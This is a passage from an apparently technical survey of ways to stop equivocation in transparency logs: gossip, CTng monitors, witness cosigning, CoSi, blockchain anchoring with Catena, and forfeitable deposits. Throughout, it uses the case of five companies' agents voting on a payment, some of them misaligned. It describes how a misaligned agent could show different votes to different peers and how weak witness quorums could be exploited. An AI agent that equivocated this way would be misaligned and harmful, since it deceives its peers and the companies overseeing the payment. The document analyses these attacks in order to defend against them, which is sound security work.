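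Lavoie assumes that honest machines form a connected network and that their updates eventually arrive, with no limit on the delay. He suggests the design for decentralised accounting, where participants can discover double spending afterwards and exclude the culprit. Detecting it afterwards would work for entries in a shared ledger that the agents can correct, but would be too late for a bank transfer.

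Gossip is harder if the platform that carries the agents' messages also runs the log. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) examine this problem for messaging apps in *Fortress*. When agents A, B and C compare checkpoints, signatures protect the comparison as long as C has the right keys for A and B. But if C loses its keys and has to start again, the platform can give A and B a false new key for C, and give C false keys for A and B. C would then be comparing checkpoints with the platform instead of with A and B. Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect this without some contact outside the platform.

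Kucherenko and colleagues' solution requires one such contact for each reset, for example scanning a code on a friend's phone. Everybody else accepts the new key only after a majority of the user's other contacts have confirmed it through the platform. In each period, either all users accept the same checkpoint or at least one honest user obtains a proof of misconduct that anyone can verify. The proof of this guarantee assumes that the protocol runs in fixed periods and that all users are always online. Kucherenko and colleagues list this as a simplification to remove later, but it is more realistic for companies' agents than for people's phones.

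But the majority rule fails in a group as small as five. To check C's new key, A has to ask B, D and E, and D and E can outvote B by reporting the same false key. The five companies would do better to give each other new keys directly.

### Readers who are cut off

All these designs depend on honest parties being able to reach each other. Dahlberg (2026), in *Follow up from weekly meet*, illustrates this limit with the dispute between Apple and the FBI over an iPhone from the San Bernardino case. If such a phone required each software update to be in a public log, investigators could show it a version of the log made only for it. The phone cannot gossip with other parties, so it can rely only on evidence that comes with the checkpoint, such as witnesses' signatures.

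An attacker can also hide equivocation by blocking only some of a reader's traffic. Nordberg and colleagues consider an attacker who temporarily controls a reader's connection and blocks only the gossip, which looks the same as a network fault. They also describe flushing attacks, in which the attacker contacts a reader repeatedly until it deletes the incriminating material, having shared it only with the attacker's machines. Readers can prevent this for checkpoints by keeping all recent ones, which Nordberg and colleagues estimate would take under 7 megabytes for 20 logs.

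Delaying C's messages by a minute is enough for the payment to go through. The three honest agents will then have proof against the operator, but the money will be gone. A cannot prevent this by waiting for a fixed number of confirmations, because D and E could stay silent, or confirm R8 to A and R8′ to C. Bracha's echoes do not work in a group of five for the same reason.

The agents therefore need a deadline. Each one sends out its checkpoint, waits long enough for any honest agent to object, and acts if it has received no conflicting checkpoint. Honest agents only need to reach each other eventually to detect a split, but they have to do so before the deadline to prevent it.

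### CTng: gossip with a deadline

The most complete design of this kind is for web certificates. Kong, James and colleagues, in *CTng*, presented in 2026, have the monitors gossip first and let browsers accept a checkpoint only after the monitors have approved it. They allow an attacker to control any number of certificate authorities and all but one of the logs, plus up to f monitors. In return, they make these assumptions:

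- There are at least 2f + 1 monitors.
- The links between monitors are good enough that the honest ones stay connected even if the f dishonest ones pass nothing on.
- Messages between honest parties arrive within a known time Δ, and their clocks differ only by a known amount.

For each log and each period, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The log builds a separate Merkle tree for the period's certificates, signs a checkpoint, and sends it to all monitors along with the entries.
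2. Each monitor forwards the first valid checkpoint it receives to the other monitors. It then waits for 2Δ, or longer if some monitors can reach each other only through others.
3. If a different checkpoint for the same log and period turns up, the two signatures prove that the log equivocated.
4. If the checkpoint or the entries do not arrive in time, the monitor signs an accusation. Accusations from f + 1 monitors convict the log, since at least one of them is honest.
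5. If the wait ends without a conflict and the entries match the root, the monitor signs the checkpoint. Any f + 1 of these partial signatures combine into one threshold signature, which no smaller number of monitors can produce.
6. Browsers download the approved checkpoints in advance and compare each certificate's inclusion proof with them.

The wait in step 2 prevents a split view. Suppose monitor M first receives R8 at noon. M forwards it, so all other honest monitors have R8 by noon plus Δ. If one of them accepted R8′ first, it did so before noon plus Δ, and the copy it forwarded reaches M by noon plus 2Δ. M therefore learns of the conflict before it signs. The time limit also allows silence to count as misconduct in step 4.

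This protection fails if messages take longer than Δ. With 32 monitors and f = 8, CTng requires only nine signatures. If an attacker delays the forwarded copies, one honest monitor may sign R8 and another R8′, and the eight dishonest monitors can then sign both, giving each the required nine. Requiring 21 signatures, the number given by the formula for Bracha's echoes, would prevent this however long messages take, and the 24 honest monitors could supply them. The lower requirement lets CTng work with a bare majority of honest monitors, but it makes safety depend on messages arriving within Δ.

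Kong and colleagues tested a prototype on virtual machines with gigabit links. They ran 32 monitors and measured the time until the last honest one had a complete signature. The standard load was 400,000 certificates an hour across eight logs, slightly more than the worldwide hourly rate in December 2024.

| Setting | Time |
|---|---|
| f = 3 | 32.77 seconds |
| f = 8 | 67.11 seconds |
| f = 8, with erasure coding | 34.51 seconds |
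| f = 3, three times the load | 77.04 seconds |
| f = 3, two logs instead of eight | 75.62 seconds |

Erasure coding splits each batch of certificates into one piece per monitor, and any half of the pieces are enough to rebuild the batch. The coding helps only when f is larger than four. Raising the number of monitors from 8 to 32 made no noticeable difference. Kong and colleagues note that they used synthetic data, did not test monitors spread around the world, and have yet to write a complete formal proof.

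The tests used ten-minute periods. In the worst case, a browser accepts a new certificate only after two periods and some message delays, so a site might wait a little over 20 minutes. Signed promises were meant to avoid a longer delay of the same kind.

The five agents would have much less data to process, so message delays would matter most. Once the log has sent its checkpoint, directly linked monitors need up to 4Δ to complete the signature, or 40 seconds with a ten-second limit. Even on a fast network, the required waiting period means they need at least 20 seconds. The agents would also need time to fetch the result. Dolev and Strong's signed broadcasts would settle the vote in 30 seconds under the same limit, without a log or monitors. For a small group with good connections, the broadcasts seem the better choice.

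Monitors become useful when the agents cannot rely on reaching each other in time. Only the monitors then need fast, dependable links, and D and E take no part in the monitors' decisions. An agent or the bank can get the signed checkpoint from any source and check it with one public key. An attacker who cuts C off can keep it waiting, but C will not accept a checkpoint that conflicts with A's as long as the assumptions about the monitors hold.

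## Witnesses that sign a log's state before it is accepted

A witness is an independent party that signs a log's checkpoint only if it extends the last checkpoint the witness signed for that log. This signature is called a cosignature. A witness only has to receive messages from the log, whereas CTng's monitors must receive messages from each other within a known time before they can safely approve a checkpoint. A reader who holds enough cosignatures can accept the checkpoint without contacting anyone, even if the reader is cut off, like the phone in Dahlberg's example.

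### What a witness checks

A witness keeps one small record per log, the size and root of the latest checkpoint it cosigned. The specification *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the exchange, which runs as follows:

1. The log's operator signs a new checkpoint and sends it to each witness. It adds the size of the checkpoint that this witness last cosigned and a consistency proof from that size to the new one.
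2. The witness checks the operator's signature and compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has on record, so that an honest operator can try again with the right proof.
3. The witness checks the proof. If the old and new sizes are equal, it checks that the roots are identical.
4. It saves the new size and root, and only then returns a cosignature that includes the time.
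5. The operator collects cosignatures until it has a quorum, the number that readers require, and publishes them with the checkpoint.
6. A reader checks the inclusion proof, the operator's signature and the cosignatures, using a list of witness keys it already has.

Suppose a witness last cosigned the four-entry checkpoint with root R4. The operator sends R8 with a valid consistency proof, and the witness cosigns. If the operator then wants the witness to cosign the other version of the log, it can ask in three ways, all of which fail.

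| Operator sends | Problem the witness finds |
|---|---|
| R8′, with old size 4 | Its record says 8 |
| R8′, with old size 8 | Same size, different root |
| R10′, with old size 8 | No valid proof leads from R8 to R10′ |

The witness never checks the entries. If E logs two votes under number 7 in the same tree, every witness will cosign the tree, so the agents still have to read the log or rely on someone who does.

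In a message to the mailing list of Sigsum, a free-software project for transparency logs, Niels (2022) argued that a single cosignature describes the witness's state rather than the log's, because the reader has to assume that it may be the witness's first. Two cosignatures from the same witness show that the larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one. A single cosignature matters to a reader because it means the witness has seen the entry and will notice if the operator later drops it. This helps only if the reader and the monitors share witnesses. If they trust separate sets, the operator can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing.

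### CoSi

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea of collecting witnesses' signatures on a statement before anyone accepts it. The scheme is meant to stop attackers who steal an authority's key and control the victim's internet connection, so that the victim can't check the statement with others. With cosigning, such an attacker must either steal many witnesses' keys as well or show the forged statement to an honest witness.

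A few dozen witnesses can simply add their signatures one after another. For thousands, Syta and colleagues designed CoSi, which merges all the signatures into one of about 100 bytes. Witness i has a secret key xᵢ and a public key Xᵢ = G^xᵢ, where G belongs to a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from Xᵢ to xᵢ. The witnesses form a tree with the authority at the top:

1. The authority sends the statement S down the tree.
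2. Each witness picks a random number vᵢ and passes up Vᵢ = G^vᵢ. Witnesses higher in the tree multiply the values that reach them, so the authority receives a single product V.
3. The authority sends down c = h(V ‖ S).
4. Each witness passes up rᵢ = vᵢ − c·xᵢ, and the witnesses above add these into a single sum r.

The pair (c, r) is the signature. To check it, a reader multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get X, computes G^r · X^c, and confirms that hashing the result with S gives c. The result equals V if everybody signed. The signature also lists the witnesses who were offline, so the reader can leave out their keys and count the rest.

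Syta and colleagues tested CoSi with a simulated delay of 200 milliseconds for each round trip between two witnesses.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Jointly computed signature from shared secrets | Impractical beyond about 32 witnesses |
| Separate signatures | Impractical beyond about 256 |
| CoSi, 2,048 witnesses | Under 2 seconds with 16 branches at each point of the tree |
| CoSi, 8,192 witnesses | Slightly over 2 seconds on average, under 3 at worst |

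The experiments used up to 33,825 witnesses, but all of them ran on 32 physical machines, and beyond 8,192 witnesses the overloaded machines distorted the results. For small groups, separate signatures were simpler and faster. Public witnesses today use separate signatures.

Syta and colleagues say that Byzantine agreement still needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones, and that CoSi makes large values of f practical. With more than 3,000 witnesses, 1,000 can collude without being able to split the log.

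### How large the quorum must be

Let n now be the number of witnesses, f the number of dishonest ones, and q the quorum. To show A and C different versions of the log, the operator needs q cosignatures on each. The two sets of signers share at least 2q − n witnesses. As in the earlier argument about agents, the attack is impossible if at least one of these must be honest:

2q − n > f

Dishonest witnesses may also refuse to sign anything. For the log to keep working without them, the honest witnesses must be able to form a quorum alone, so q ≤ n − f. Putting the largest permitted q into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, or n > 3f.

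So the witnesses need n ≥ 3f + 1, the same threshold that applied to agents without chips. The agents now need only 2f + 1, because the cosigned log acts as their trusted component. f is counted separately for agents and witnesses. For example, five agents, two of them misaligned, can use four witnesses, one of them dishonest, with a quorum of three. That makes nine machines instead of the seven in Bracha's protocol, but the witnesses do not vote on the payment, and the same four can serve thousands of other groups.

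The argument sets no limit on message delays. Unlike in CTng, a late message only makes the agents wait.

The size of the quorum also sets the balance between safety and availability. Requiring signatures from q of n witnesses prevents a split view with up to 2q − n − 1 dishonest witnesses, and lets the log keep running with up to n − q silent ones.

| Policy | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Silent witnesses tolerated |
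|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |

### Two out of three

Sigsum's tools come with ready-made policies that specify which logs and witnesses to trust and how many cosignatures to require. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) includes a test policy that requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, and a comment in the file gives reasonable reliability as the reason. By the formula, such a policy tolerates no dishonest witnesses.

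Suppose the witnesses are W1, W2 and W3, and W2 colludes with the operator. The operator sends R8 to W1 and R8′ to W3. W1 and W3 are honest, and each cosigns the version it receives because that version correctly extends the last checkpoint it signed. W2 cosigns both versions. A and B receive R8 with cosignatures from W1 and W2, while C receives R8′ with cosignatures from W2 and W3. All three agents find a valid quorum, and the payment vote splits.

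This attack is easier when the operator runs one of the witnesses. CHAINS, a research project at the Swedish university KTH, shows a Sigsum policy that requires two of three witnesses, run by the company Glasklar Teknik, the VPN provider Mullvad and Filippo Valsorda. Glasklar also runs the log, so it could create a split view without an accomplice. Valsorda's company Geomys could do the same with the keyserver it operates, whose policy requires two of three witnesses, run by Google's TrustFabric team, Mullvad and Geomys. These policies protect users if someone steals only the log's key, because the thief would still need a dishonest witness. But they don't protect users against the operator, which a transparency log is supposed to hold to account.

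Readers can fix this by requiring all three cosignatures, but then one offline witness stops the log. Alternatively, they can add a fourth witness and require three cosignatures.

Niels proposed making the attack harder for any quorum by requiring the operator to commit to a checkpoint before learning which witness was asking for it. The operator then could not reliably give W1 one version and W3 the other. In the current protocol, however, the operator contacts the witnesses, so it knows which one it is dealing with.

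Some logs deliberately set a low quorum for ordinary readers and a higher one for monitors. In Valsorda's example, readers require cosignatures from 3 of 10 witnesses. The log's operator could then show two readers different trees even if all ten witnesses were honest, because two groups of three need not overlap. He therefore says that monitors must regularly receive cosignatures from at least 8 of the 10, since any eight witnesses include at least one of a reader's three. If f of the n witnesses are dishonest, the two quorums must add up to more than n + f, so with one dishonest witness the monitors would need nine. This arrangement detects split views but doesn't prevent them. That is adequate for a keyserver, but A and C could still act on different votes before a monitor noticed that it could not get its eight cosignatures.

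Monitors also have to reject old checkpoints, which they can recognise by the time in each cosignature. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) points out that an operator can hide an entry from a monitor by serving old checkpoints, and that this leaves no proof of misconduct because neither the log nor any witness has broken a rule.

### Echo broadcast among the agents

The agents could do without a log and cosign each other's votes. This is called echo broadcast, a shorter relative of Bracha's protocol:

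1. E sends its vote to all members.
2. Each member signs an echo of the first vote it receives from E under number 7 and returns it to E.
3. E collects (n + f + 1)/2 echoes, rounded up, attaches them to the vote and sends out the bundle.
4. Members accept a vote only with these echoes.

The number in step 3 is the smallest q for which 2q − n > f. A cosigned checkpoint is thus an echo broadcast in which the log's operator is the sender and the witnesses return the echoes. Both methods give only weak non-equivocation, because E can still withhold the finished bundle from C.

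As in Bracha's protocol, D and E can block a group of five by not replying. Outside witnesses avoid this because D and E are not among them. But the agents then depend on parties who have no stake in whether their payment goes through, and the agents have to search the log for duplicate votes. An echo broadcast needs no such search, because each member remembers which numbers it has echoed, so a second vote under number 7 gets no echoes.

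The agents can combine the advantages of both if each runs its own log, with positions as statement numbers, and the public witnesses cosign these five logs like any others. Nobody then has to search for duplicates or trust a separate operator. To equivocate, E would need accomplices among the witnesses. If E sends R8 to two of four honest witnesses and R8′ to the other two, neither version reaches a quorum of three. Each pair will refuse the other's version from then on, which permanently locks E's log but harms no other agent. In a shared log, an honest operator that restarts from an old backup could cause the same deadlock, and then nobody could vote.

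The five companies could also run the witnesses themselves, as programs that their agents cannot reach. The quorum would then have to tolerate dishonest companies instead of misaligned agents. A quorum of four out of five would prevent a split even if two companies cheated, although those two could still halt the voting. If D and E are misaligned but their companies are honest, D and E could neither cause a split nor halt the voting.

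### The public witnesses in 2026

The Witness Network, a public project, keeps a list of logs that participating witnesses automatically agree to cosign. Valsorda submitted three lines of configuration to get his keyserver witnessed. A witness needs so little storage and computing power that several organisations offer the service free, but few promise to keep it running.

| Operator | What it offers |
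|---|---|
| Google's TrustFabric team | Development and staging witnesses; production witness in preparation |
| IPng Networks, a network operator | Testing and staging witnesses; production witness under construction, with no launch date |
| Geomys, a software maintenance company | Staging witness |
| Glasklar, Mullvad and Tillitis | Production witnesses for Sigsum |

Google TrustFabric's development witness is one of the three in the keyserver's policy, but the team warns that nobody should rely on it for any purpose and that they may withdraw or reset it without notice. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* tells users to expect bugs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes the service as best-effort but promises to support the existing witnesses until December 2029. IPng has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests per second, so adding five logs for five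 agents would make no difference.

The three production witnesses are not very independent. Rudberg points out that Glasklar, Mullvad and Tillitis have the same parent company, and calls this a weakness that later policies will probably reduce. According to Sigsum's *About*, Glasklar also leads Sigsum's development and Mullvad pays for it. An earlier network had a similar problem. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines built for witnessing. But TrustFabric operates the network, so trust in all 15 depends on one team's reputation.

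If witnesses with a common owner count as one, the agents can find four separate operators, just enough for a quorum of three out of four. But three of the four would be staging services, and two of those, Google's and IPng's, run versions of the same software, so a bug in it could make both cosign a false checkpoint. These witnesses would be good enough for a test, but for real payments the companies would do better to run their own or pay for a service with guarantees, which Google's team says it is willing to discuss.

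### One second or ten

Witnesses delay an entry because the operator has to settle on a checkpoint and then wait for their replies. Developers discussed how long this delay should be in *Witnessing for high-traffic log* (2024), a February thread on the Sigsum mailing list. One of them, Hayden Blauzvern, works on Sigstore, which signs and logs software packages. Sigstore's log changed with every new entry, so two witnesses hardly ever saw the same checkpoint, and the team had resorted to publishing a separate checkpoint for witnesses every five minutes. Blauzvern wanted a delay of about one second and wrote that ten seconds would break existing programs that time out sooner.

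Rasmus Dahlberg answered that Sigsum planned to accept a delay of five to ten seconds. Its log would pick a checkpoint, gather as many cosignatures as possible in that time, and then repeat the process. A witness that hasn't replied after ten seconds is probably offline, so waiting longer would add few cosignatures. The alternative was to publish as soon as the minimum number had arrived, which is faster but gives monitors fewer cosignatures.

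Valsorda told the Sigsum mailing list that he thought one second was feasible, with the log spending 500 milliseconds collecting new entries and 500 waiting for witnesses. A round trip between the American west coast and Europe takes under 150 milliseconds, which leaves a witness 350 milliseconds to check the checkpoint, update its database and sign. Nobody had tried the fastest variant at that point, according to another message to the list (2024). Valsorda now reports that witnesses add less than a second to his keyserver's one-second checkpoint interval.

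A vote would therefore wait up to about two seconds for its proof. The smartcards that Levin and colleagues tested needed a quarter of a second or less per vote, while Dolev and Strong's signed broadcasts take thirty seconds with a ten-second limit on message delivery. Witnesses seem better than signed broadcasts for agents that communicate over the public internet, where some messages would take longer than any limit short enough to be convenient.

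### Witnesses that forget

A witness protects readers only as long as it keeps its record of what it signed. Suppose it cosigns R8, crashes and restarts with an empty record. The operator can then submit R8′ as the first checkpoint of a new log, with an old size of zero and no proof, and the witness will cosign it. The witness is honest, but it has the same effect on the quorum as a dishonest one. If the policy requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, one such restart is enough to allow a split view.

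Nucleus' *Split-Trust*, the guide to an open-source system for logging the actions of AI agents, warns of this fault in the system's own witness program. The program keeps its records only in memory, so users must connect a permanent database before relying on it. Google's notice that it may reset its development witness implies the same problem.

A witness can also lose its record of the latest state it signed if it handles two requests at once. The protocol's specification gives the example of one request for size N and another for the larger size N + K. The witness checks both against its old record, saves N + K and cosigns it, then saves N and cosigns that too. Its record has now moved back by K entries, so the operator can replace those entries and obtain another cosignature. To prevent this, the witness must check and save in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

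Valsorda's policies let an operator run several witness machines, any of which can sign on its behalf, so the service stays available if one breaks down. The machines would have to share a record, because otherwise a log could send R8 to one and R8′ to another and get the honest operator's cosignature on both.

### One signer counted twice

A reader's software can also count logs incorrectly. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* describes such a flaw in Sigstore's verification software, which developers fixed in 2026 in version 1.1.5. Users could require entries in several logs so that an attacker who took over one log could not deceive them, but the software counted entries instead of logs. A single compromised log could therefore meet the requirement by entering the same item at several positions. Sigstore's signing tool Cosign was unaffected because it requires only one log.

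The quorum formula assumes q different signers. Nucleus counts a witness only once, however many cosignatures it sends, and rejects any policy that requires more signers than it lists. But no program can detect that three companies have the same owner, or that one operator controls every witness. Nucleus recommends that users working alone run all their own witnesses, placing three with different cloud providers and requiring cosignatures from two. This protects the user's log if someone breaks into one machine, but it would give the other four companies no assurance, since the user controls the whole quorum.

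### Trusted hardware returns

Misuse of a witness's key is harder to detect than misuse of a log's key. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that outsiders can compare a log's signatures with its contents, but witnesses keep no history of what they signed. Someone who steals W2's key can cosign R8′ in private, and W2's record will show nothing unusual.

*Confidential computing*, a 2025 Transparency.dev Summit talk, reports that the witness network relies mainly on custom hardware to protect its keys. Glasklar generates its log and witness keys with Sigsum's tools for YubiHSMs, small plug-in devices that store keys and sign with them. The talk's speaker, Adit Sachde, built a prototype witness that runs in a protected area of Google's cloud. Google's key service lets only one approved version of the program use the key, an AMD processor attests which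 version is running, and a public record of the settings lets outsiders check that the operator has not given anyone else access. Users therefore have to trust AMD and Google instead of the witness's operator.

Software witnesses thus bring back part of the dependence on hardware that they were meant to remove. The dependence is smaller because the agents need no chips of their own, and a broken chip in one witness counts as one dishonest witness, which a good quorum tolerates. The quorum gives this protection only if the witnesses use different hardware. If four witnesses ran on the same AMD processor, one attack like the one Shen and Qin carried out could compromise them all.

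Protecting the key is also not enough if the witness keeps its record in an ordinary database. A YubiHSM will sign whatever the witness program passes to it, so an operator who restores last week's database can get a second cosignature even though the key is safe. Sachde similarly doubts that a log operator with secure hardware on its own premises could offer the same guarantees as the cloud version, because the operator could roll back the database. A trinket's counter, which never goes backwards, would solve this if every cosignature had to include its current value.

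### Committees that are small and hard to corrupt

Attackers can target a fixed group of witnesses. In *Consistency-or-Die*, Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues argue that such a group must be large enough to resist corruption but small enough for users to check its signatures quickly. Finding many trustworthy outsiders is also hard. They consider the 10 to 50 members in existing proposals highly inadequate for services like WhatsApp, where a split view could expose the messages of more than a billion people.

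CoSi addresses the checking problem by merging the witnesses' Schnorr signatures into one that stays about the same size for 10 witnesses or 10,000. But Schnorr signatures would not be safe against quantum computers. The witness protocol now recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which are much longer, and no comparable way of merging them is in use. Fifty of them would add 121 kilobytes to every proof.

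A 2024 proposal to the internet standards body IETF, *updates in witness ecosystem*, suggests relying on a threshold of public witnesses that each serve many logs, so a messaging company would not have to recruit its own committee. The work per log is small enough for this to be realistic. But a witness that serves thousands of logs is a more valuable target, and the present network is still far from having ten independent operators.

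Brorsson and colleagues propose drawing the committee from the users. In each period, the provider first sends everyone its signed view of the log. Every user's device applies a verifiable random function to a shared random value, using its own secret key. If the result falls below a set limit, the device is on the committee and signs the view it received, with a proof that the draw was fair. An attacker can't bribe or hack the members in advance, because nobody else knows who they are until they have signed. A device that does not find enough signatures on its own view permanently stops using the service.

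The quorums below keep the chance of a successful attack at about 1 in 2⁸⁰ when there are a billion users and a fifth of them do not respond.

| Malicious users | Signatures required |
|---|---|
| 1% | 944 |
| 5% | 1,306 |
| 10% | 2,152 |
| 15% | 4,260 |
| 20% | 12,584 |

By the paper's own cautious estimate, a device would take about 24 seconds to check the largest of these quorums. The method fails once a third of all active users are malicious, which is the same 3f + 1 threshold applied to the whole population.

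Its weak point seems to be the list of users. The calculation assumes each person has one registered key, but the provider registers the accounts. A dishonest provider could invent users until a third of the total were fake. Brorsson and colleagues argue that the list should be public. Outsiders could then look for sudden growth, but they could not tell from the list which accounts are real.

Five agents are too few for a random draw, since any committee chosen from them could contain both D and E. A random draw is also less necessary for a group this small, because an attacker would have to corrupt E and two of the four witnesses to split the witnesses' vote, which may cost more than a single payment brings in. The attack could become profitable if thousands of groups rely on the same four witnesses, because the attacker could then cheat all of them at once.

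## Blockchains as a shared broadcast medium

Witnesses can protect readers only after someone has recruited them and given every reader a correct list of their keys. A public blockchain already has thousands of machines maintaining one ordered list, and anyone can pay to add an entry. Agents can use it much like the broadcast channel that gives strong non-equivocation, but they have to wait until an entry is final.

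### How a blockchain produces one list

Bitcoin's list exists to stop people from spending the same coin twice. A Bitcoin transaction has inputs and outputs. Each output assigns an amount of money to a public key, and the holder of the private key spends it by naming it as an input of a new transaction. Nobody may spend an output twice. The network enforces this as follows:

1. The owner signs a transaction and sends it to the network, whose machines pass it on to each other.
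2. Miners, who compete to extend the list, gather new transactions into a block. They leave out any transaction that spends an output somebody has already spent.
3. Each miner works on a puzzle that only trial and error can solve. The puzzle is hard enough that the whole network needs ten minutes on average.
4. The winner publishes the block. Its 80-byte header contains the hash of the previous header and the Merkle root of the block's transactions.
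5. If two miners finish at almost the same time, the others soon settle on the branch with more work behind it and drop the other.

To replace an old entry, an attacker has to redo the work for its block and all later ones faster than everyone else extends the chain. Each new block therefore makes the entry safer, and most users accept it after six blocks.

Ethereum and other proof-of-stake chains use votes instead of puzzles. Each validator locks up some of the chain's own currency, called a stake, and an entry becomes final when validators with at least two thirds of the total stake have voted for it. Two conflicting histories cannot both become final unless attackers hold at least a third of the stake. This follows from the same quorum argument as for witnesses, except that votes are weighted by stake.

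A final entry comes close to strong non-equivocation because A, B and C all read the same list, so E cannot post its vote where only A and B will find it. The list is not quite a broadcast channel, since readers learn of the entry at different times, and someone who controls C's internet connection can keep the entry from C altogether.

### Catena

Publishing votes on a blockchain does not stop E from publishing two of them under number 7, any more than an ordinary log does. In 2017, Tomescu and Devadas, in *Catena*, solved this by making each statement spend money from the previous one. If E kept a Catena log of its votes, it would work like this:

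1. E publishes a first transaction, the genesis transaction, which identifies the log. The other agents have to obtain it reliably beforehand, as they would a public key.
2. Every transaction in the log has two outputs. One holds up to 80 bytes of data and is unspendable, and E writes the hash of its vote there. The other, the continuation output, returns the rest of the money to E.
3. To make its next statement, E creates a transaction whose first input spends the latest continuation output.

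Statement 7 is whichever transaction spends the continuation output of statement 6. If E signs one such transaction with "approve" and another with "reject", both spend the same output, so miners will include only one.

Before C accepts statement 7, it checks that

1. the transaction has the right format,
2. a Merkle proof places it in a block,
3. its first input spends the continuation output of statement 6,
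4. the signature matches the log's key, and
5. at least six blocks confirm it.

Without the third check, E could get two unconnected transactions onto the blockchain and show one to A and the other to C.

In an ordinary log, C has to read all the entries or rely on a monitor to know that no earlier vote 7 exists. With Catena, C needs only the proof for statement 7, because the miners have already ruled out any rival. Keybase, a directory of public keys, wrote its root hash to Bitcoin in separate transactions that were signed with a fixed key but not chained together, so a phone could not tell whether the machines it asked for these transactions had withheld one. It had to download the whole blockchain to check.

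A chain that runs programs can enforce further rules. In EthIKS, a version of the key directory CONIKS on Ethereum, the miners also check the directory's own rules, which raises the fees. A similar program for the agents could keep a table of agents and statement numbers and reject a second vote from the same agent under the same number.

E's log also remains consistent if somebody steals its key. The thief can make statements in E's name, take the money in the log, or end the log by spending the output in a transaction with the wrong format, but cannot show A and C different statements under the same number. With an ordinary log, a thief who has the key can do that unless witnesses or readers compare checkpoints.

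### Downloads, delays and fees

A phone can check a Catena log because it needs only the block headers and about 600 bytes per statement (a 235-byte transaction and a Merkle proof of up to 350 bytes). In November 2016, the headers totaled about 35 megabytes, while the full blockchain was almost 90 gigabytes. The headers grow by about 4.2 megabytes a year, so they should now total about 77 megabytes.

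The wait is much longer than with witnesses. A log can add one statement per block, and six blocks take an hour on average. Because mining is random, six blocks take more than 90 minutes about 12% of the time and more than two hours about 2% of the time.

Each statement cost about 12 US cents in fees in November 2016, when a bitcoin was worth $707. A statement in every block would have cost less than $17.50 a day. Fees depend on demand for space in the next block, and their dollar value also rises with the price of bitcoin. At a price a hundred times higher, the same fee in bitcoin would be about $12. An operator can put a Merkle root into the transaction so that one statement, and one fee, covers any number of log entries.

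Tomescu and Devadas also suggest that several servers share one Catena log, with each able to spend the continuation output. Miners then decide whose statement comes next. For the payment vote, this would be slower than separate logs. Five votes would need five consecutive blocks, and the last would have six confirmations after about 100 minutes. With a log for each agent, all five votes could go into the same block and have six confirmations after an hour. A shared log also lets D and E take every place in it by offering higher fees, unless the agents agree on a maximum fee.

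As a test, Tomescu and Devadas connected Catena to CONIKS, whose users otherwise have to compare the provider's signed roots among themselves. The connection was easy to build, taking 66 new lines of code on the server and 89 in the test client. They also reduced the publication rate from one root a minute to one every ten minutes. The test setup did not yet prevent equivocation, because the client did not keep track of past roots and would have needed more work.

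### Anchoring a log at intervals

A log's operator can save money by writing only occasional checkpoints to the blockchain, a practice called anchoring. The log runs at its usual speed between anchors. Once a checkpoint is final, a reader who checks the log against it will catch an operator who shows them a different history up to that point. Some systems that record AI agents' actions also use anchoring.

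For example, in the split view between R8 and R8′, the operator might later anchor R10, which extends R8. C would then find no consistency proof from R8′ to R10. The anchors need Catena's chaining because the operator could otherwise anchor both trees and point each reader to a different transaction.

Keybase anchored its directory every six hours and paid about 7 cents each time, or 28 cents a day. Allowing an hour for confirmation, a split view could last up to seven hours before an attentive reader discovered it. The agents can avoid this risk by waiting for the next anchor to be confirmed before they pay, about four hours on average. If they pay at once, the anchor only helps them discover a split view afterwards.

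As with witnesses, the agents still have to look for duplicate votes within the log themselves.

### Deposits that equivocation forfeits

A blockchain can also discourage equivocation without recording any of the statements. In *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (2015), Ruffing, Kate and Schröder proposed that a sender lock up a bitcoin deposit and lose it by equivocating. They designed a kind of signature called an accountable assertion, which reveals the sender's private key only if the sender makes two statements under the same number.

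Their construction uses a hash function for which the key's owner, and nobody else, can find two inputs with the same result. E has a private key a and a public key X = G^a, with G as in the CoSi scheme. The hash of a statement v with an additional number r is

Ch(v; r) = G^v · X^r = G^(v + a·r)

E fixes one hash value in advance for statement number 7. When it votes, it uses a to calculate an r for which Ch(v; r) equals this value, and sends r along with the vote. The other agents recompute the hash to check it. If E also produces a valid r′ for a different vote v′, then

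v + a·r = v′ + a·r′, and so a = (v − v′) / (r′ − r)

where the arithmetic is modulo the size of the group. Anyone who has both votes can now calculate E's private key.

The hash values for all the numbers form a tree with 64 levels, and E publishes only the root. Changing a value higher up in the tree also reveals the key. On a laptop, creating an assertion took about 9 milliseconds and checking one about 4. Each assertion takes up 4,160 bytes, which is a lot for a one-word vote, but the agents wait for the blockchain only once, when E makes the deposit.

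The deposit has an expiry date, and the other agents ignore E's statements after that date. Ruffing and colleagues describe two versions:

- With a named beneficiary, spending the deposit before it expires requires both E's key and the beneficiary's. A beneficiary who learns E's key can take the money at once. If E behaves, it gets the money back a few hours after the expiry date.
- Without a beneficiary, nobody can touch the deposit until shortly after it expires. If E's key is public by then, every miner will try to claim the money, and whoever finds the next block will probably get it.

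In the second version, E could mine too and try to win back its own deposit. Let m be E's share of the network's computing power and L the loss E should expect from equivocating. The deposit d then has to satisfy

d ≥ L · (1 − m) / (1 − 2m)

With a quarter of the computing power, the deposit must be 1.5 times the intended loss. With 40%, it must be three times that loss, and as m approaches one half, the required deposit grows without limit. If a beneficiary is named, a deposit equal to the intended loss is enough, provided the beneficiary is not working with E.

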